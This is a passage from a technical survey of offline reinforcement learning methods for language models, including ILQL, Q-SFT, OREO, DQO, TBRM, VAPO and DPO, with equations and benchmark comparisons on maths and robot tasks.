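*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LaMo, which fine-tunes GPT-2 to predict a robot's next action from its past states and actions and the total reward it should still collect. This is a form of imitation and needs no value estimates. On walking tasks, where most steps give a reward, LaMo and the value methods performed about equally well when trained on the full data. On Kitchen, where rewards are sparse, the value method CQL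 scored almost zero. Shi and colleagues attribute the weakness of value methods on sparse-reward tasks to backups, which spread rewards slowly to earlier steps.

Other papers report very different numbers for the same Kitchen datasets:

| Dataset and source | Imitation | CQL | IQL | LaMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial (Shi and colleagues) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Partial (Kostrikov and colleagues) | 38.0 | 49.8 | 46.3 | – |
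| Complete (Shi and colleagues) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 64.2 |
| Complete (Kostrikov and colleagues) | 65.0 | 43.8 | 62.5 | – |

Timing is part of the explanation, since Shi and colleagues averaged scores over the last fifth of training and report that CQL began reasonably well on Kitchen before it overfitted. But their score for plain imitation on the complete dataset is 0.0, compared with 65.0 in the other paper, so their baselines may also have had poor settings. LaMo's 64.2 is no better than the higher imitation score. The results show that CQL can be fragile when rewards are sparse, but not that sparse rewards make value methods fail in general, since IQL did well on Kitchen in three of its four results and made progress in the mazes.

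### Is the length of the task the real problem?

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested how well offline methods perform with almost unlimited data. They generated up to a billion steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and gave a reward only for reaching the goal. They gave the learner compact states instead of images and checked that the data covered what it needed, so neither image processing nor gaps in the data could explain a failure.

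IQL, two other value-based methods and plain imitation all failed completely on the hardest task, moving eight cubes. On the other tasks, performance often levelled off far below full success. Making one method's network 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't master them. The same methods solved versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data from the same source, so the robots and the type of reward can't have been the problem.

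Park and colleagues blame the horizon, and *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tests this with a simulated combination lock. The lock has up to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward by one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. One learner used one-step backups. The other used targets that reach $n = 64$ steps ahead:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

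Both learners matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and their error grew with the distance from the goal. The one-step learner's targets were wrong because they contained the errors of all later estimates. If each backup added an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the total error would be about 4.1 after 4,096 one-step backups but only 0.064 after 64 longer ones.

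Targets that reach further ahead also helped on several of the robot tasks. Splitting the policy into one part that picks intermediate goals and another that reaches them helped on a different set of tasks. Only methods that did both achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks, and none mastered all four. Plain imitation, which has no value estimates, also improved when Park and colleagues split the policy this way, so errors in the value estimates can't be the whole explanation.

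These findings suggest that the horizon may matter more than whether the task involves robots or text. A 10,000-token answer has a longer horizon than the largest combination lock. If each 25-token sentence is a single action, the same answer needs only 400 backups. ArCHer shortens the chain in the same way by using whole turns as actions. However, nobody has shown that the combination-lock result holds for text, and larger units have drawbacks. A 64-step target relies on the actions in the stored segment being reasonably good, so a mistake in the middle lowers the estimates for the sound steps before it.

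*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from worse ones, even with unlimited data and no randomness. For example, two openings of an answer may look equally good for 50 tokens, although only one leads to a solution. A learner that sees only 50-token segments can't tell them apart unless it has a reliable estimate of what comes afterwards.

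### What is easier about text

In some respects, text is an easier setting than robot control. A robot's poor action may end well by chance, and IQL needs its separate function $V$ partly to avoid overrating such actions. Text doesn't have this problem, because appending a given token to a prefix always produces the same result. A trainer can also sample new endings from any prefix, as VinePPO does, which would be very difficult with a physical robot.

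A language model also starts out competent, whereas the robot policies usually start from random weights. It already gives most implausible tokens almost no probability, so a rule that keeps it close to sensible text excludes little of value. But training can also damage abilities the model already has. In the PPO runs by Yuan and colleagues, a badly initialised value network quickly destroyed the long reasoning the model had already learned. With a pretrained value network, the answers no longer collapsed in length.

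### Value networks can work on long answers

A month after VC-PPO, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) extended it into a fuller training method. With VAPO, the same type of 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 with ordinary PPO and 50 with DAPO, a leading method without a value network. Three runs all peaked between 60 and 61, and none crashed.

VAPO keeps the two earlier repairs and adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each response:

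$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\, l}$$

For 1,000 tokens this gives 0.98, and for 10,000 tokens 0.998. The final reward's direct weight falls to about 37% at 5% of the response's length from the end, or 500 tokens in a 10,000-token response. With a fixed 0.95, it would fall that far in 20 tokens. For much earlier tokens, the advantage still depends almost entirely on the value network, so that network needs to be accurate.

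The researchers removed one part of the recipe at a time:

| Part removed | AIME score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for the value network | 33 |
| $\lambda$ adjusted to length | 45 |
| Wider upper limit for clipping | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several answers per prompt | 55 |

Removing the parts that make the value estimates accurate lowers VAPO's score the most. Its ten-point lead over DAPO comes only partly from the value network, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without this imitation, the lead is four points.

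VC-PPO and VAPO both succeeded by training the value network on final rewards, with no bootstrapping. This works online because the policy has just written the text, so the rewards measure how well that policy does. On stored text, the same training would measure how well the original writers did, much like the one-step method that failed in the ant mazes. To stitch, an offline learner still has to bootstrap, which introduces errors through a long chain of backups.

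## Which offline methods have worked for language models?

The earliest offline methods for language models kept the long chain of value backups used in robot control. Later methods replaced that chain with a single equation that extends to the end of the response, and some recent ones use no value estimates.

### ILQL: learned values adjust an existing model

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, adapted IQL to text. Their method, ILQL, uses IQL's losses to learn $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ for every token, and adds a small CQL penalty on tokens that the data don't contain.

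IQL then trains a policy to imitate the stored actions, with exponential weights. This proved unstable with language models, so ILQL skips it. One copy of the model, $\pi_\beta$, simply imitates the data, and the learned values adjust its probabilities while it writes:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$$

Suppose the imitating model gives "72" a probability of 70% and "62" a probability of 30%, and their advantages are +0.2 and −0.6. With $\beta = 4$, the probability of "62" falls to about 2%.

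One test was a dialogue game in which GPT-2 small asked questions about a hidden image. It lost a point for every turn in which the image could not yet be identified from the dialogue. The stored dialogues already scored well, and ILQL (−5.21) scored about the same as imitation (−5.25). The researchers then added a penalty for questions answered yes or no, which were common in the data. Imitation now scored −10.85, imitation of only the best dialogues −7.48, a one-step value method −5.91 and ILQL −5.57. Most of the improvement over imitation came from using values, and ILQL's repeated backups added only about 0.3 points.

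ILQL took about twice as long to train as imitation. It needs three networks during training and two to generate text.

### Q-SFT: probabilities as values

Q-SFT, the method of Hong and colleagues, needs no separate value outputs. Under its weighted loss, the probability of a token approaches its target value $w$ times its frequency in the data:

$$p(a \mid s) \approx w(s,a)\, \pi_\beta(a \mid s)$$

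Suppose 70% of the stored answers continue with "72", which has a value of 0.9, and 30% continue with "62", which has a value of 0.05. The trained probabilities of these tokens approach 0.63 and 0.015, and the other tokens share the rest. Dividing each probability by the token's frequency recovers its value, which is why the target for the preceding token includes this division.

Q-SFT generates text much as ILQL does, with $p$ in place of the advantage:

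$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\, p(a \mid s)\big)$$

On WebShop, a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters scored 0.63 when trained with Q-SFT, 0.57 with an offline version of ArCHer and 0.55 with imitation. The Q-SFT model did slightly better than the far larger GPT-3.5, which produced the training data and scored 0.60 when prompted to reason step by step. However, Q-SFT still computes each target from only one token ahead.

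### OREO and DQO: one equation to the end of the response

The next methods use the equation behind DPO's implicit reward, known as the soft Bellman equation. For the best policy under the drift penalty, a token's log-ratio times $\beta$ equals its reward plus the change in value. Adding this up from token $t$ to the end cancels all the values in between:

$$V^*(s_t) = \sum_{k \ge t} \Big( r_k - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid s_k)} \Big)$$

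The sum is the same for every continuation, regardless of its quality or who wrote it. Suppose the reference model gives a right answer and a wrong one with equal probability, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The sum is $1 - \log(0.731/0.5) = 0.62$ for the right answer and $0 - \log(0.269/0.5) = 0.62$ for the wrong one.

A value network trained on stored text with only the final rewards would learn only how well the original writers did. Here the log-ratio corrects for this, so a training target can extend to the end of the response and still lead towards the best policy. The equation holds exactly for each response only because appending a token is deterministic.

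Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, train a policy and a separate value network to satisfy the summed equation at every token. With one final reward $R$, the value network minimises

$$L_V = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \Big( V_\phi(s_t) - R + \beta \sum_{k \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid s_k)} \Big)^2$$

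The policy minimises the same squared error, but at each position only the current token's log-ratio receives a gradient. A further penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. For the smaller maths model, the stored data were ten of its own answers to each training problem, marked right or wrong. This method, OREO, beat the other offline methods in the comparison (accuracy or success rate in per cent):

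| Training | MATH, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | MATH, DeepSeekMath 7B | ALFWorld, unseen rooms, MiniCPM 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (starting point) | 47.5 | 46.8 | 67.2 |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 50.3 | 47.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 49.2 | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| OREO | 52.5 | 49.2 | 79.1 |

The token-level version did better than one whose policy loss used the equation only for the response as a whole, and about as well as one that treated each reasoning step as a single action. Assigning credit within the response therefore helped, but assigning it per token had no clear benefit over assigning it per step.

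The value network also evaluated steps more accurately than the policy's log-ratios did. After one wrong calculation, its estimate fell from 0.82 to 0.39, while the log-ratios changed much less. Using the value network to select among candidate next steps during generation raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by up to 17.9% relative to ordinary decoding.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*, reached a similar method, DQO, by a different route. They define

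$$Q(s,a) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + V_\phi(s)$$

The reference model's log-probabilities are counted as part of the reward. The language model also serves as the Q network, but $V_\phi$ is still a separate network.

DQO provides the most direct evidence that longer backups help on text. When $\lambda$ is 1, each target runs to the end of the response. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95 reduced a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2% on grade-school math problems and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH.

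DQO also uses importance weights for whole answers, capped at about 2.7. Leaving these weights out of the policy's loss lowered its score on grade-school problems to below 59%. DQO beat DPO by only one point on those problems. Its lead was larger with a Qwen model trained on olympiad problems, which scored 74.2% on MATH with DQO, 71.4% with imitation of correct answers and 68.2% with DPO.

### TBRM: add the errors, then square

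Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, remove the separate value network by treating the model's raw output scores $z_\theta(s,a)$ as Q-values. The value of a state then follows from the same scores:

$$V_\theta(s) = \log \sum_a \exp z_\theta(s,a)$$

The Bellman error of a token is the gap between its Q-value and the target one step ahead. The classical approach squares each error and adds the squares. TBRM adds the errors along the whole response and squares the total. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

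$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( V_\theta(s_1) - \frac{R(\tau)}{\beta} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \Big)^2$$

The TBRM loss requires only the final reward, the policy and the reference model. However, errors within a response can cancel out. Errors of +2 and −2 at two tokens would add 8 to the classical loss but nothing to the TBRM loss.

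In its gradient, every token's log-probability has the same weight, proportional to

$$\frac{R(\tau)}{\beta} - V_\theta(s_1) - \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

This is close to REINFORCE with a learned baseline and a drift penalty. Any finer division of credit has to come from how the network generalises across responses.

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the best policy using data from any source, provided the data has good enough coverage. Their bound uses the same state-action coverage as Jia and colleagues. For text, this is no easier to achieve than coverage of whole responses.

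The TBRM experiments were online, with the current model writing new answers at each training step and learning from them. With four answers per problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model trained with TBRM scored 30.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.9% with GRPO. TBRM's average lead across six benchmarks was 1.3 points. With one answer per problem, TBRM scored slightly below PPO on the same AIME (24.1% against 25.4%), matched or beat it on the other five benchmarks, and used a third less memory. TBRM can therefore compete with these methods without a critic, clipping or importance ratios, but the experiments didn't test training on a fixed dataset.

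### Policy gradients on stored answers

A simpler option is to apply REINFORCE to stored answers as if the current model had just written them. The resulting update is not a correct policy gradient, because the policy gradient formula averages over text sampled from the current policy. The update makes good stored answers more likely and bad ones less likely, whether or not the current model would write them.

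Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Python programs that people had written for about 4,000 programming problems. They put four solutions to a problem in each group, at least one right and one wrong, and computed GRPO's advantage from graded rewards. A program earned 1 for passing all tests, −0.1 for failing one and −1 for not compiling. Training a small add-on to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model took less than 30 hours on one graphics card. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, by difficulty:

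| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Competition, within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.42 | 8.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.38 | 6.29 |
| Offline policy gradient | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.67 | 11.54 |

The offline policy gradient nearly doubled the model's success rate on competition problems, from a very low base, but supervised fine-tuning did better on the easiest ones. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the 7-billion-parameter model didn't improve (64.4% before and 64.0% after). A model with half a billion parameters barely improved on the harder benchmark until the researchers exponentiated the advantages. Exponentiating makes every weight positive, so training becomes a form of weighted imitation.

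Negative weights are risky offline. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing a stored wrong answer down long after the model has stopped writing it. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, avoid this by replacing the logarithm with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which can't fall below zero:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i R_i\, \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)^{1/|y_i|}, \qquad R_i = \pm 1$$

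As a wrong answer becomes less likely, its effect on the weights now shrinks.

In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been trained on 666,000 worked solutions from a DeepSeek model answered 6,068 hard questions eight times each. After filtering, 30,215 answers remained, about half of them correct. Training the Qwen model on this fixed set raised its accuracy from 85.7% to 90.9% on the 2024 AIME and from 84.2% to 85.6% on the 2025 AIME. Its answers also became 36% longer on the 2024 exam and 53% longer on the 2025 exam.

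Lu and colleagues argue that offline training is more stable than GRPO and needs less computation for experiments, since developers can generate the answers once and reuse them in many runs. They didn't run GRPO on the same model and questions, so their results don't show which works better. They expect the stored answers to limit how well a model trained offline can perform.

### Wrong answers that contain right steps

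Training on a failed answer to the pen question also lowers the probability of its correct first sentence, which successful answers need. With fresh samples, the model's successful answers offset this effect, but with stored data, training keeps reusing the same wrong answer even after the model has changed.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that updates from good and bad responses opposed each other much more strongly on maths problems than on chat or film reviews. On maths, the gradients from wrong answers were also larger. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the loss from PCL-Reasoner eventually caused a sudden drop in accuracy.

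That loss weakens the update from a wrong answer only after its probability has fallen. Oh and colleagues weaken it earlier, by predicting where training is heading. They extend the change from the reference model to the current one:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^{1+\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{-\lambda}$$

(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in DQO.) The predicted probability then sets the size of the update:

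$$\frac{1}{|y|}\, R\; \hat\pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and training has lowered the probability of one from 80% to 60%. With $\lambda = 2$, its predicted probability is 17%. If every token of a wrong answer followed this pattern, the answer's update would have a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.60.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and eight stored answers per problem, the average over seven maths benchmarks was 51.8%. The same loss without the prediction gave 46.3%, DPO 47.9% and supervised fine-tuning 40.8%. Adding the prediction helped less with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (2.0 points) and the Llama model (1.2 points). Most of the benefit came from weakening the updates from wrong answers. Oh and colleagues report accuracy comparable to GRPO and DAPO with a fraction of the GPU hours.

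### Why DPO spread and Q-learning did not

DPO applies the summed soft Bellman equation to pairs of responses, so the starting value cancels. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

Training only has to compute the probabilities of stored text, much as supervised fine-tuning does. It needs no value network, chain of backups or maximum over untried tokens. ILQL, by comparison, needs new output layers, a slowly updated copy of the value network and an adjustment to the token probabilities at every step of generation.

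DPO could also use the comparisons that developers were already collecting, and it cost less than PPO, which Wang and colleagues note was too expensive for most users. No experiment has tested these reasons separately, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

DPO's advantages are weaker in mathematics. A checkable answer already has a reward, so turning answers into pairs is unnecessary, and a problem with only wrong answers provides no pairs. In the OREO comparison, DPO raised the smaller model's MATH score by 1.7 points, while imitating correct answers raised it by 2.8. The conflict that Oh and colleagues measured may help explain why DPO works better in chat than in long reasoning.

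### Does it help to generate new responses?

Tang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024), compared offline preference training, which uses fixed data, with online training, which uses fresh responses. Online training did better for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data explained the gap by itself. The gap also appeared with losses that don't compare pairs, and larger policies didn't close it.

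Offline training made models better at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing good ones. Online training had the opposite effect.

Training may not need new responses at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline DPO with online DPO, GRPO and a semi-online DPO that only occasionally updates the model generating the responses. On maths problems and open-ended instructions, the online and semi-online methods performed about equally well, and all clearly beat offline DPO. OREO also kept improving over three rounds of training when Wang and colleagues generated a new dataset after each round, while imitation of correct answers began to level off.

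### Which changes recur

The methods differ most from robot control in how far ahead their targets reach and whether they need a separate value estimate:

| Method | Target reaches | Separate value estimate | What keeps the model close to its start or its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | next token | yes | imitating model used during generation |
| Q-SFT | next token | no | imitating model used during generation |
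| OREO, DQO | end of response | yes | penalty relative to the reference model |
| TBRM, DPO | end of response | no | penalty relative to the reference model |
| PCL-Reasoner | end of response | no | training on the starting model's own answers |

The evidence is strongest for longer backups, because DQO's test changed only $\lambda$. Dropping the separate critic simplifies training and reduces the computation needed, but it doesn't always improve results. OREO keeps its critic, and its token-level version beat the version that applied the equation only to whole responses.

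Nearly all of these methods keep the model close to its starting point or its data. In the newer maths experiments, the data already came from the starting model, as OREO, DQO, PCL-Reasoner and Future Policy Approximation all trained the model on answers it had generated before training. These datasets are offline only in that they stay fixed during training, and they cover what the model is likely to write far better than someone else's text would. Wu and colleagues' human-written programs are a harder test, and the gains there were less consistent.
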